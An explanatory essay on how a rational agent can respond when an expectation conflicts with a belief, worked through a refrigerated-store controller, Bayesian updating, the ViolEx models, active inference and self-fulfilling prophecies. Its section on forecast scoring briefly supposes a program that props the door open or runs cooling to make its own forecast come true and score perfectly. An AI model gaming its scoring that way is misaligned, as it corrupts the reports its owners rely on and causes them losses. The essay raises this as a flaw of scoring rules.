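# How a Rational Agent Can Respond When Its Expectation and Its Belief Disagree

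## What it means for an expectation to clash with a belief

An expectation is a standing representation of how things are or will be. For example, a shopkeeper may expect a delivery on Tuesday. A belief is what someone now takes to be the case given all their evidence. Usually the two agree, and nobody has reason to distinguish them. They clash when Tuesday evening comes and the delivery has not arrived. The shopkeeper can still say that it should have come, but she believes that it did not.

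A clash is a disagreement between an expectation and a current belief about the same matter. It can arise in any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have all written about clashes, mostly under other names and with slightly different definitions. A rational agent might respond to a clash by changing the world, looking for more evidence, waiting, disregarding what it has learned or giving up the expectation. Which of these it should do depends partly on the kind of expectation it had, and the everyday word "expect" covers some very different kinds.

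### The cold store

Suppose a program controls a refrigerated storeroom full of food. The program expects the storeroom to be cold but is not certain. The storeroom was warm on one in five past inspections, so the program assigns a probability of 0.2 that it is warm now.

That 0.2 is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident the controller is that the store is warm. The store itself need not be random, since it is already either warm or cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls such a number a credence. Credences in a set of rival possibilities that covers every case should be non-negative and sum to 1, so a controller that gives 0.2 to "warm" should give 0.8 to "cold". According to Loewer (2018), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, a person's degree of belief in a proposition measures how willing they are to act on it in pursuit of what they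 prefer.

A thermometer in the store reads either "warm" or "cold", and it is right 90% of the time whichever state the store is in. It now reads "warm". Bayesians hold that the controller should respond by conditionalisation, the rule that the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence just learned:

new P(warm) = old P(warm, given the reading "warm")

To calculate the right-hand side, the controller multiplies the old probability of each state of the store by the chance of a "warm" reading in that state. It then divides each product by the sum of the two products, which is 0.26.

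| State of the store | Probability before the reading | Chance of a "warm" reading in that state | Product | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 9/13, about 0.69 |
| Cold | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.26 = 4/13, about 0.31 |

Counting cases shows why the answer is 0.69 when the thermometer is right 90% of the time. In a hundred occasions like this one, the store is warm on twenty, and the thermometer reads "warm" on eighteen of those. The store is cold on the other eighty, and the thermometer wrongly reads "warm" on eight of those. So eighteen of the twenty-six "warm" readings are correct. Using odds is quicker. A "warm" reading is nine times as probable if the store is warm as if it is cold, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The odds on "warm" were 1 to 4 before the reading, and multiplying by nine makes them 9 to 4.

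The controller can start emergency cooling, which costs 30 and saves the stock, or leave the store alone, which loses nothing if the store is cold and 100 if it is warm. The expected loss of an option is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Before the reading, leaving the store alone had an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30, so the controller was right to do nothing. After the reading, its expected loss is about 69, which is more than the 30 that cooling costs.

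The two options break even when the probability of "warm" is 0.3. Because that is below one half, acting against the expectation can be the better choice even when the controller's belief favours it. At a probability of 0.4, for example, the store would more likely be cold than warm, but cooling would still be better. A clash and a reason to act are therefore distinct, although both are present in the example.

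Loewer notes that some critics of this way of measuring belief object that people have no precise degrees of belief, and others that the Bayesian conditions are so weak that almost any reasoning can satisfy them. The first objection has little force against a program that stores 0.2 as a number. The second has more, because conditionalisation determines how a degree of belief changes but not where it starts. It took the controller from 0.2 to 0.69, and the same evidence would have taken a controller that started at 0.02 to about 0.16.

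### How one agent can hold both

After the update, the controller believes that the store is probably warm. If it also still expects the store to be cold, it may seem to contradict itself, and on one reading it would. Suppose it gave "warm" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.69 at the same moment. Based on the lower probability, it would accept 20 for a ticket that pays 100 if the store is warm. Based on the higher one, it would buy the ticket back for 69, losing 49 whatever the temperature. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes arguments from such bets as a test of whether a set of credences defeats itself in practice.

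A rational agent can keep an expectation that conflicts with its belief only if the two differ in when the agent formed them, how general they are, or what role they play, because the agent cannot assign two different probabilities to the same claim at the same time.

A difference in time is the easiest to make sense of. The controller's 0.2 comes from before the reading and its 0.69 from after it, and an agent can remember what it used to think without still thinking it. Bolander and Grosinger, in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, build a formal logic on this difference, separating what an agent expects of actions that have not yet happened from what it believes once they have. In their main example, a woman called Hanna has a cup of coffee and a sugar dispenser that contains salt. A robot, Rob, knows about the salt and reasons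 about what Hanna will think at each stage.

The model has two possible worlds, one with sugar in the dispenser and one with salt, and two relations between them. A plausibility ordering ranks the worlds by how likely Hanna finds them in advance. An indistinguishability relation records which worlds she will still be unable to tell apart after making her observations. Hanna expects a claim if it holds in the most plausible of the worlds she could not tell apart beforehand, and she believes it if it holds in the most plausible of the worlds she cannot tell apart afterwards. If she never tastes the contents, both sets contain both worlds, so she expects sugar and believes it is sugar. If she tastes the contents and they are salt, she can rule out the sugar world, so she believes, and indeed knows, that the dispenser contains salt. The plausibility ordering is unchanged, so "Hanna expects sugar"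 is also true. This is consistent with "Hanna believes it is not sugar" because the two statements concern different sets of worlds.

Bolander and Grosinger point out that belief is then a conditional expectation, meaning what the agent expects on the condition that it receives certain further information. This resembles conditionalisation. The controller, too, could have worked out before looking that a "warm" reading would take it to 0.69 and a "cold" one to about 0.03.

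A separate notion of expectation is needed because an expectation about the future is not always a present belief about what an action will bring. Hanna, for example, is about to toss a coin that she thinks is biased towards heads. She expects heads, in the sense that she finds it the most plausible outcome. She does not believe the toss will give heads, if that means believing that every possible outcome is heads, because she knows that tails can come up. This is true whether she tosses the coin under a cup and never sees the result or tosses it in the open and sees it at once. If she tosses it in the open and it lands tails, she has a false expectation but no false belief.

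The logic does not fit the cold store exactly. It models firm belief, which would let Hanna pour from the dispenser without hesitating, whereas the controller's belief comes in degrees. Tasting also settles the question permanently, which a thermometer with a 10% error rate cannot do. The logic has an action for inconclusive information, such as Rob telling Hanna that the dispenser contains salt. Because she trusts him, the salt world becomes the more plausible one for her, but her expectation changes along with her belief, so the two no longer clash.

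A thermometer reading is better described as a datum, which is the term *The cognitive structure of surprise* (Lorini and Castelfranchi, 2007) uses for sensor information that may become a belief. In that paper's account, an agent that is actively checking an expectation is surprised when a datum conflicts with it, and the degree of surprise depends on the probability the agent had given the expectation. An agent that was not checking anything can still be astonished a moment later, when it considers what it perceived and realises that it would not have expected it. Neither reaction is a clash between expectation and belief, which occurs only if the agent changes its mind after weighing the datum. For example, the controller that began with a probability of only 0.02 for "warm" should be more surprised by the same reading than a controller with a weaker expectation of cold, yet it ends at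 about 0.16 and still believes that the store is cold.

An expectation can also persist despite a contrary belief because it covers more than the case at hand. "This store is cold on four inspections out of five" is a claim about a long run of days. It is consistent with a probability of 0.69 that the store is warm today, and one warm day hardly affects it. Much of what people call expecting is general in this way.

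Wallace and Rovatsos (2015), in *A Computational Framework for Practical Social Reasoning*, present the expectation-strategy-behaviour framework, a method for programming agents that deal with other agents. An expectation in this framework is a rule with a condition, a statement that the agent would believe if the condition held, and a test, which is an event the agent can observe. The rule also has two responses, one for when the test confirms the statement and one for when it does not, and each changes the agent's set of expectations. Strategies limit how far ahead the agent works out these changes, and behaviours are rules that turn the resulting beliefs into conduct.

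The simplest example uses five levels of trust. An agent dealing with a stranger starts at the middle level. The agent raises its trust by one level if the dealing goes well and lowers it by two if it goes badly. A bad report from a trusted witness lowers trust by one level. A behaviour rule might stop the agent from sending sensitive information to anyone it trusts less than the middle level.

Wallace and Rovatsos had in mind hidden facts about other agents, such as their intentions, but the inside of a closed store is similarly hidden from its controller. In their format, the controller's expectation could have the condition that the refrigeration is switched on, the statement that the store is cold, and the thermometer reading as its test. If the thermometer reads "cold", the controller keeps the expectation. If it reads "warm", the controller replaces it with the expectation that the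 store is warm. Wallace and Rovatsos deliberately keep the "expected belief" in such a rule separate from the agent's ordinary beliefs. The expected belief can then influence the rest of the agent's reasoning only through an explicit behaviour rule, and the designer has to think about the context and the test before writing it down.

Under this definition, the designer has foreseen the clash and chosen the response in advance. This is convenient when the designer chose well, but the format does not ensure that the response matches the one an agent would reach by conditionalisation. The two can differ, as in the trust example, where one behaviour rule stops all dealings with an agent whose trust level has reached the bottom. Witnesses' reports can only lower the level and only a good dealing can raise it, so trust that has fallen that far never recovers, however well the other agent behaves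 afterwards.

### Forecasts and targets

Neither a remembered probability nor a general rule gives the controller a reason to change the temperature, but an expectation that sets a requirement does. A manager who tells a new employee "I expect this store to be cold" is telling the employee to keep it cold, and an employee who answers that it will probably be warm has mistaken the requirement for a prediction.

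Philosophers describe the difference as one of direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so if the two disagree, the belief is at fault and its holder should change it. A goal or an order, by contrast, is something the world should fit. The best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and the detective should change it.

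An expectation can be a forecast or a target. A forecast only predicts, so it is wrong if the world turns out differently. A target is an expectation that the agent is also committed to making true, such as a required temperature.

Ordinary speech does not distinguish the two, and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has offered an explanation. In his analysis, an expectation in the full sense combines a belief that an event will happen with a goal concerning that event. When the event fails to occur, the agent is disappointed if it wanted the event and relieved if it did not. In the cold store example, the thermometer reading affects the belief but not the goal. The controller has mostly given up its prediction that the store will be cold, but it wants the store cold as much as before.

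An agent can have a goal in this sense without having a target. A farmer who expects rain and badly wants it satisfies Castelfranchi's definition, but can do nothing to make it rain. Castelfranchi also does not always use "expectation" this way. In the work on surprise, Lorini and Castelfranchi class expectations as purely informational states, distinct from desires and intentions.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead distinguished expectations by how people respond when they are disappointed. People are prepared to change their cognitive expectations when reality fails to match them, but they uphold their normative expectations anyway. Science relies on cognitive expectations, so a result that contradicts a theory counts against it. Law relies on normative ones, since a burglary gives nobody a reason to repeal the law against burglary. The victim believes that somebody broke in, yet she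 continues to expect people not to. Luhmann thought that anyone who forms expectations in an uncertain world will sometimes be disappointed and benefits from knowing beforehand how they will react, so he made that prepared reaction part of what defines each kind of expectation. He also acknowledged that the two kinds often blend in everyday life.

Luhmann's contrast resembles direction of fit but is not the same. People can uphold a norm for years without acting to enforce it, whereas a target involves a commitment to act. Luhmann was also describing how societies cope with disappointment, which leaves open whether someone is right to keep an expectation after it is disappointed. It makes sense to uphold the law against burglary after someone breaks it, but a person who kept predicting sunshine while it rained would be wrong.

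Software designers have drawn on both sides of this contrast. *Expectation-Oriented Modeling* (Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss, 2005) represents agents' beliefs as empirical predictions and their intentions as desired predictions, and its models combine probabilistic expectations with normative ones. This shared format is useful for predicting what an agent will do, since its beliefs and aims both affect its conduct. It also makes it important to record which predictions represent beliefs and which represent intentions.

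The controller's memory, for instance, might contain the entry "store: cold", which could be either a forecast or a target. If it is a forecast, the reading shows that it is probably wrong, and the controller should move from 0.2 to 0.69. The controller may well then cool the store, but its reason will be to avoid losing 100, not to make the forecast come true. If a program's only job were to predict the temperature, and it switched on the cooling to keep its predictions accurate, those predictions would be useless to anyone who wanted to know whether the refrigeration was working.

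If the entry is a target, the reading gives the controller no reason to change it. A controller that raised the required temperature every time the store warmed up would always find the store at the required temperature, and the food would spoil. The controller should keep both a forecast of what the temperature will be and a target for what it should be, and use the reading to correct only the forecast. What it should do today also depends on the cost of cooling and the expected loss from doing nothing. Cooling is worthwhile at a cost of 30 because that expected loss is about 69. If cooling cost 80, the controller would do better to leave the store alone and keep the same target, even though the store would probably not meet it.

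## The possible responses and what might govern the choice

A controller that believes its store is warm but still expects it to be cold can respond in five ways, which differ in what they change.

| Response | What it alters | What the controller might do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | The world | Start emergency cooling |
| Exploring | The evidence | Read a second thermometer |
| Waiting | Nothing yet | Take no action while further readings arrive |
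| Ignoring | The weight given to the evidence | Treat the "warm" reading as a fault and keep the probability of "warm" at 0.2 |
| Revising | The expectation | Replace the entry "store: cold" with "store: warm" |

An agent can respond to a clash by revising its expectation, which is often the right response when the expectation is a forecast. The other four responses, enforcing, exploring, waiting and ignoring, all leave the expectation in place. Ignoring includes discounting, where the agent gives a report less weight because it knows or suspects that the source is unreliable. It also includes deliberate ignorance, where the agent chooses not to obtain or use relevant information that it could get with little or no effort or expense.

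Waiting and ignoring look the same from outside, since the controller does nothing in either case. The difference shows when a second thermometer, whose errors are independent of the first one's, also reads "warm". A controller that was waiting had already raised its probability to 0.69, and now raises it to about 0.95. A controller that ignored the first reading is still at 0.2, and rises only to 0.69.

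One action can also serve as two kinds of response. If the controller runs the cooling for five minutes and checks whether the reading falls, it both cools the store and tests the thermometer.

### The ViolEx model

Psychologists have mostly studied how people respond to a clash, which may differ from how they should respond. The closest published scheme to these five responses is the ViolEx model, short for "violated expectations". *Psychological Responses to Violations of Expectations* (Gollwitzer, Thorwart and Meissner, 2018) sets out its original form, which had three responses. In accommodation, people change the expectation to fit the outcome. In assimilation, they act to make future outcomes fit the expectation, or avoid situations where the outcome might not fit. In immunization, they reduce the outcome's effect on the expectation, for example by doubting the data.

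Panitz, Endres and colleagues (2021), in *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance*, added a fourth response, experimentation, in their ViolEx 2.0 model. Experimentation is behaviour that aims to produce valid information, whether or not that information supports the expectation. Their running example is a person reaching for an object. She steers her hand to where she expects it to arrive (assimilation). If she misses, she may change what she expects her arm to do (accommodation) or blame the poor light (immunization). Infants who wave their limbs may be experimenting, because they need to learn what their movements do before they can steer them.

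Experimentation is close to exploring, but Panitz and colleagues avoided the word "exploration", partly because some researchers use it to mean choosing at random. Accommodation is broader than revising, since it includes becoming more confident in an expectation after an outcome confirms it.

Assimilation matches enforcing less well. A person who assimilates aims to confirm an expectation and need not be committed to making it true for any other reason. A program that cooled a store only to keep its predictions accurate would be assimilating. Assimilation also includes behaviour that restricts the evidence without changing the world. Gollwitzer and colleagues give the example of fear avoidance. For instance, a patient who expects an activity to hurt stops doing it and never finds out whether it would.

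Immunization takes two forms. In the data-oriented form, people ignore the evidence by denying it, distrusting its source or treating the case as an exception. In the concept-oriented form, they reinterpret the expectation so that the evidence no longer counts against it. For example, someone who expects hostility from a group and meets a smiling member of it may decide that the smile hides hostile feelings. This person accepts the evidence but changes what the expectation means, which is a kind of revising that protects the expectation from ever being wrong.

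The original model listed assimilation as an immediate response to a violated expectation, alongside accommodation and immunization. In version 2.0 it mostly comes earlier, when a person sees a possible violation ahead and acts to prevent it. This makes sense because nobody can change an outcome that has already happened. If the store was warm at noon, emergency cooling can only affect the temperature after that. Panitz and colleagues do allow a past violation to lead to assimilation indirectly. The violation makes the person less confident in the expectation, so they look for confirmation to restore that confidence.

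Panitz and colleagues also proposed conditions that favour each response. High uncertainty should favour experimentation, because people with a vague expectation have little to confirm and much to gain by making it more precise. Assimilation should become more common as people grow confident, provided they feel able to influence the outcome. Revision may be most likely after violations of moderate size, since people often ignore small violations as noise and may dismiss very large ones as exceptions. Panitz and colleagues present this inverted U as a possibility that needs more research.

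### What people choose

ViolEx is one of several competing models. In *Why expectations do or do not change after expectation violation*, Pinquart, Endres and colleagues (2021) compared seven models they found by checking 2,204 results from a database of psychological research. All seven include changing the expectation. Six include playing down the contrary information, and the seventh implies it. Four include seeking or producing confirming evidence. None covers every process that Pinquart and colleagues identified, and nobody had tested any of them as a whole.

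Only one of the seven models includes anything like waiting. In that model, which Neal Roese and Jeffrey Sherman published in 2007, people may "tag" an expectation with the contrary information and evaluate it later. Pinquart and colleagues found evidence that people use all the other processes, but no research on whether tagging makes people more or less likely to change their expectations later. Their table of responses also omits an impartial search for evidence, which ViolEx 2.0 added as "experimentation" later in the year their paper appeared.

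In *Predicting coping with expectation violations*, Pietzsch and Pinquart (2023) tested what leads people to favour one response over another. They randomly divided 124 adults, with an average age of about 24 and roughly half of them psychology students, into two equal groups. All participants read 16 short stories in which something turned out worse than a character expected. For each story, they rated from 1 to 4 how useful it would be for the character to act so that the expectation came true in future, to adapt the expectation, or to treat the event as an exception.

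In the experimental group, the stories included three cues, each of which could be high or low. High consistency meant that the same thing had happened repeatedly, high distinctiveness meant that it happened only in this situation, and high consensus meant that it also happened to other people. The control group read the same stories with irrelevant details in place of the cues. The results below show how far the experimental group's ratings of each response were above or below the participants' own averages for that response.

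| What the story described | Assimilation | Accommodation | Immunization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, in this situation only | **+0.57** | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Repeated, in many situations | +0.25 | **+0.61** | −0.93 |
| Not repeated, in this situation only | −0.56 | −0.35 | **+1.08** |
| Not repeated, but other situations had gone wrong too | −0.26 | −0.08 | **+0.51** |

The figures in bold are for the responses that Pietzsch and Pinquart had predicted, and each was significantly higher than the other two in its row. Consensus made little difference. The clearest exception among the individual stories was one about someone who missed a bus. The cues favoured treating this as a one-off, but participants preferred assimilation, probably because anyone can avoid missing a bus by leaving earlier.

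Participants in the study advised fictional characters, so people might behave differently when their own expectations fail. They also had no option to investigate or wait. Immunization is also hard to measure, as *Expectations do not need to be accurate to be maintained* notes.

Conditionalisation would produce roughly the pattern in the table. After one "warm" reading, the controller that began with a probability of 0.02 that the store is warm still believes it is cold, so it leaves the cooling off and might seem to have ignored the reading. A second, independent "warm" reading raises the probability to about 0.62, and the controller starts the cooling. It gave both readings their full weight, but a confident agent that does this can look from outside like one that immunizes itself against a single surprise and changes its belief after repeated ones.

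*Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a computer model of learning. In that model, the same learning process produces both immunization and changes in expectations, without a separate defence mechanism. The outcome depends on which of two ways of adapting finishes first. However, the simulated learners could only receive information, not seek it.

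None of these findings accounts for how serious a mistake would be. In *Expectation Violation and Cognitive Dissonance Theory* (2023), Aubert-Teillaud, Bran and Vaidis propose that people weigh the probability and severity of two errors, giving up a correct expectation and keeping an incorrect one. The cold store's break-even probability of 0.3 reflects the same comparison. Wrongly giving up "cold" wastes 30 on cooling, while wrongly keeping it costs 70 more than cooling would have.

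### When Prophecy Fails

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the most famous case of people keeping an expectation after it failed. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. When no saucers came, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the followers then believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger attributed such behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs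 conflict with each other or with what they have done.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found a very different account. The group had sought converts for months before the date, through magazines, press releases and a planned book. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also influenced the group. Martin's followers treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house. She wrote the message about the spared world only after he returned and declared that his doubts had gone. Kelly adds that researchers who studied other groups after failed prophecies generally did not find the increase in recruiting that the book describes.

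The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow, because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to their beliefs about UFOs. Kelly answers that only continued belief in the specific prophecy would support the book. Gulyas and Kelly can both be right if Martin's followers gave up the forecast of a flood on a particular day but kept the general belief that extraterrestrials were in contact with them. One missed date is strong evidence against the forecast but much weaker evidence against the general belief.

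Cognitive dissonance theory does not depend on this one case, but some of its other evidence has also weakened. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of the theory's main experiments, discussed in *When Replication Fails*, did not reproduce the original effect.

### Active inference

The psychological models list several responses and then look for conditions that favour each. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, derives them all from a single quantity. In this theory an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce the observations it receives, o. It also has a distribution Q(s), which represents its current beliefs about the hidden state. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define the variational free energy of those beliefs as:

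F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

The sum runs over the possible hidden states, and P(o, s) is the probability that the agent's model gives to a state and an observation together. The same quantity can take two other forms:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. E is an average over the agent's beliefs. The term −ln P(o) in the upper line is the surprise of the observation, which is large when it had a low probability under the model. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than the surprise. The two are equal when Q(s) is P(s | o), the result of conditionalisation.

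The lower line expresses free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the agent has moved from its earlier beliefs, and accuracy is how well its new beliefs explain the observation. Suppose the controller sees the "warm" reading and keeps its probability of "warm" at 0.2. Complexity is zero, but its beliefs explain the reading badly, with an accuracy of about −1.86, so free energy is about 1.86. If it raises that probability to 0.69, complexity rises to about 0.57 and accuracy improves to about −0.78, giving a free energy of about 1.35, the lowest possible value.

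So far this only restates Bayesian updating. To choose actions, the agent estimates the free energy it can expect from each policy, π, which is a sequence of actions. If its approximate beliefs are close to the exact ones, the expected free energy is:

G(π) = − E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o | C)]

The first average is the policy's epistemic value, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the resulting observations. The second is its pragmatic value, or how well those observations match the agent's preferences, C. Both have a minus sign, so a policy with more of either has a lower expected free energy, and the agent is more likely to choose it.

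Active inference covers all five responses, including revising, enforcing, exploring and waiting. An agent revises when it changes its beliefs about the state of the world, Q(s), to reduce variational free energy, F. It enforces when it picks a policy for its pragmatic value, which is how well the expected outcomes match its preferences. It explores when it picks a policy for its epistemic value, which is how much it expects to learn. It waits when doing nothing has the lowest expected free energy, G.

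Whether an agent ignores a signal depends on precision, the confidence it assigns to that signal. If the controller treats its thermometer as right only 60% of the time, a "warm" reading raises its probability for warm to only about 0.27, which is too low to justify cooling. At 50%, the reading has no effect. Precision also affects whether an agent explores. Before the reading, consulting the 90% thermometer has an epistemic value of about 0.25 in the units of these formulas, but consulting one that the controller treats as right half the time has an epistemic value of zero, so the controller has no reason to consult it.

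The formulas do not guarantee that the agent's precision is correct. A controller that treats a good thermometer as worthless can minimise free energy perfectly and still let the food spoil. Low precision can therefore reflect either justified discounting or unjustified dismissal, and telling them apart requires knowing how reliable the source really is.

### Simulating ViolEx

In *Active Inference and Psychology of Expectations*, Raghuveer and Endres (2023) used active inference to simulate all the ViolEx responses. They interpreted the balance between complexity and accuracy as a balance between immunization and accommodation, and the balance between epistemic and pragmatic value as a balance between experimentation and assimilation.

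In a simulation designed to study experimentation and assimilation, an agent chose between two slot machines. It could pick a machine directly or first take a hint, which counted as experimentation. The better machine paid out 90% of the time, and the hint was right 90% of the time. When the better machine stayed the same, a cautious agent took a hint early on, briefly considered another after a loss, and otherwise chose directly. It took hints for longer when the better machine could change, and longer still when it also had to learn how accurate the hints were. Agents with a stronger preference for winning without a hint took fewer hints, even when they were losing more often than winning.

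These results are consistent with the hypothesis that uncertainty encourages experimentation. They are weaker evidence about people, since Raghuveer and Endres set the agents' preferences themselves and did not compare the simulated choices with human ones. The framework's treatment of confidence is more useful. An agent can store its experience as counts, so that 5 and 5 give the same even odds as 50 and 50. One further observation moves an agent with the smaller counts from 50% to about 55%, but one with the larger counts only to about 50.5%. An expectation can therefore persist because the agent distrusts the new signal or because it has a lot of earlier experience, and these two causes require different remedies.

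Raghuveer (2025) later became more critical of the wider theory, arguing in *Active Inference, Psychology, and Philosophy* that active inference is useful for formalising models such as ViolEx but inadequate as a theory of perception and goal-directed action. One reason is that the theory fixes an agent's possible states in advance, whereas living things develop new ones.

### The dark-room objection

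If agents try to minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. People and animals do not do this. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed the problem in a 2012 paper, and defenders of the theory have two main replies.

One reply to the objection is that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model gives a high probability to eating, moving and meeting others would find a long stay in an empty room very surprising. This answers the objection, but only by relying on what the model contains. A critic can fairly say that the animal's preferences now explain why it leaves the room, and that minimising surprise adds little to the explanation unless somebody can specify those preferences independently of the behaviour.

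The other reply is that expected free energy rewards curiosity. Sajid and colleagues show that an agent minimising it avoids ambiguous situations, where observations reveal little about the hidden state, such as being in the dark rather than in a well-lit environment. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, similarly argue that agents that are still learning seek out situations they cannot yet predict, because learning about these will make them less surprised in the long run. They also warn of the opposite problem, a "curiosity trap" in which an agent that cares only about uncertainty keeps choosing actions with random results.

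This reply depends on which formula the theory uses. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to extend free energy to future observations, and that at least one of them produces agents that do not seek information. They keep the version above because they want to model curious agents. Curiosity is therefore assumed in choosing the formula and does not follow from minimising surprise alone. It also runs out as the agent learns. Once an agent knows everything about its dark room, staying there has no epistemic value, but neither does going to another place it already knows, so only its preferences can make it go there.

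### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

Critics also charge that active inference blurs belief and desire. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes an organism whose model contains an expectation, such as a desired temperature, that it must satisfy through action because perception cannot. The expectation then encodes what the organism wants. In the cold store, the controller would use a single entry for both its forecast and its target. If it gives "cold" a high probability because cold is its target, it will need more evidence than it should before it believes that the store is warm.

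More recent versions avoid this by storing predictions and preferences separately. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) give their simulated agents one distribution for what they predict and another for what they prefer. An agent can then accurately predict outcomes it does not prefer, and the difference between the two distributions gives it a reason to act. Pazem and colleagues likewise use one preference distribution while their agent learns about its environment and a different one when it pursues a goal. The charge is therefore a good one against a model that uses a single entry for both prediction and preference, but much weaker against these.

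Even so, a preference in active inference has the form of a probability distribution, and this can affect what the agent does. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, uses probabilities for beliefs and separate numbers, called utilities, for how good each outcome would be. The agent picks the action with the highest average utility, as the controller did when deciding whether to cool the store. Sajid and colleagues point out that a utility can be converted into the logarithm of a preferred probability and back, so the two approaches can look like different notations for the same thing. But they add that matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward.

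Suppose the controller's preference distribution gives 0.8 to "cold" and 0.2 to "warm", and it has a perfect thermometer. A policy that always keeps the store cold has an expected free energy of about 0.22. A policy that leaves the store warm one time in five matches the distribution exactly and has an expected free energy of zero, so the controller would prefer it. An expected-utility maximiser that preferred cold to warm would always keep the store cold if cooling had no drawbacks. A designer who knows about this difference can reduce it by giving "cold" a preferred probability close to 1.

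The two approaches also value evidence differently. In expected-utility theory, information is worth only as much as it improves the agent's decisions. If emergency cooling cost 120, more than the largest possible loss of stock, the controller would leave the store alone whatever the thermometer read, so the reading would be worth nothing. In active inference, the reading would still have an epistemic value of about 0.25, and an agent with no better action available would check the thermometer.

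## Changing the world to fit the expectation

Enforcing an expectation means changing the world to match it. This is rational if the expectation is a target, the agent has enough control over the outcome, and acting costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. The cold store meets all three conditions after the "warm" reading because its owner requires it to be cold, the emergency cooling works, and cooling costs 30, which is less than the expected loss of about 69.

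An agent may have only partial control over the outcome. If the emergency cooling saves the stock only with probability q, starting it costs 30 for certain and averts an expected loss of 69 × q, so it is worth starting only if q is above about 0.43. A worn-out unit that works four times in ten would not be worth starting, even though the store is probably warm and the target is the same as before. A second "warm" reading would raise the probability of "warm" to about 0.95 and lower the threshold to about 0.31, making even that unit worth starting.

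The controller also can't change what has already happened. Suppose that, if the store is warm, the owner has already lost 60 of the 100 by the time the reading arrives. Cooling can then save at most 40, so the expected saving is about 28, and the controller should not spend 30 to get it.

### Making a forecast come true

None of this gives an agent a reason to act just to make its forecast come true. If the controller had started the cooling before the reading, just to keep the store cold as forecast, it would have spent 30 to avert an expected loss of 20, leaving the owner 10 worse off on average.

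The damage can be greater when the forecast is of something bad. One common way to score forecasts is by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "warm" counted as 1 and "cold" as 0. Lower scores are better. This rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster has no influence over the outcome. A forecaster who cannot affect the store gets the best average score by reporting its real degree of belief, and if it reports 0.69 it can expect a score of about 0.21. A forecaster with access to the door can report 1, prop the door open and score a perfect zero, while the owner loses 100.

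Something similar happened in October 2025 on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, where users were betting on which words speakers would use during an earnings call at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, deliberately closed the call with a list of such words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking", which were part of an $84,000 betting market according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). In remarks quoted by Tangermann in Futurism, he told listeners that he had been tracking the market and wanted to get the words in before the call ended. Armstrong was fulfilling other people's forecasts and not his own, but the effect on the forecasts was the same. The bets on those words came true because he said them, regardless of what Coinbase would otherwise have discussed.

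### Self-fulfilling expectations

Some expectations come true because people act on them, even though nobody sets out to enforce them. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors come to believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. The withdrawals make their initially false belief true.

A person's expectation can also affect her own performance. Suppose a nervous speaker's talk will go well with probability 0.7 if she thinks it probably will, and 0.3 if she thinks it probably won't. Either 0.7 or 0.3 would be an accurate degree of belief if she held it. Her evidence doesn't support one over the other, but she has a good practical reason to prefer 0.7 and can do so without losing accuracy. That reason doesn't justify a degree of belief of 0.95, because the talk would still go well only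 70% of the time.

People are not free to believe whatever they like about their own future. The LessWrong post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* argues that reality makes the belief "I will go to the beach this evening" true or false in the same way as "it will rain this evening". A tsunami may close the beach, or the person may not feel like going. The belief is not circular either, since people normally believe that they will go because they have decided to, not the other way round. This seems right about the beach, but it does not settle the speaker's case, in which the belief itself changes the odds. The post explicitly leaves such beliefs aside.

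### Hard promises

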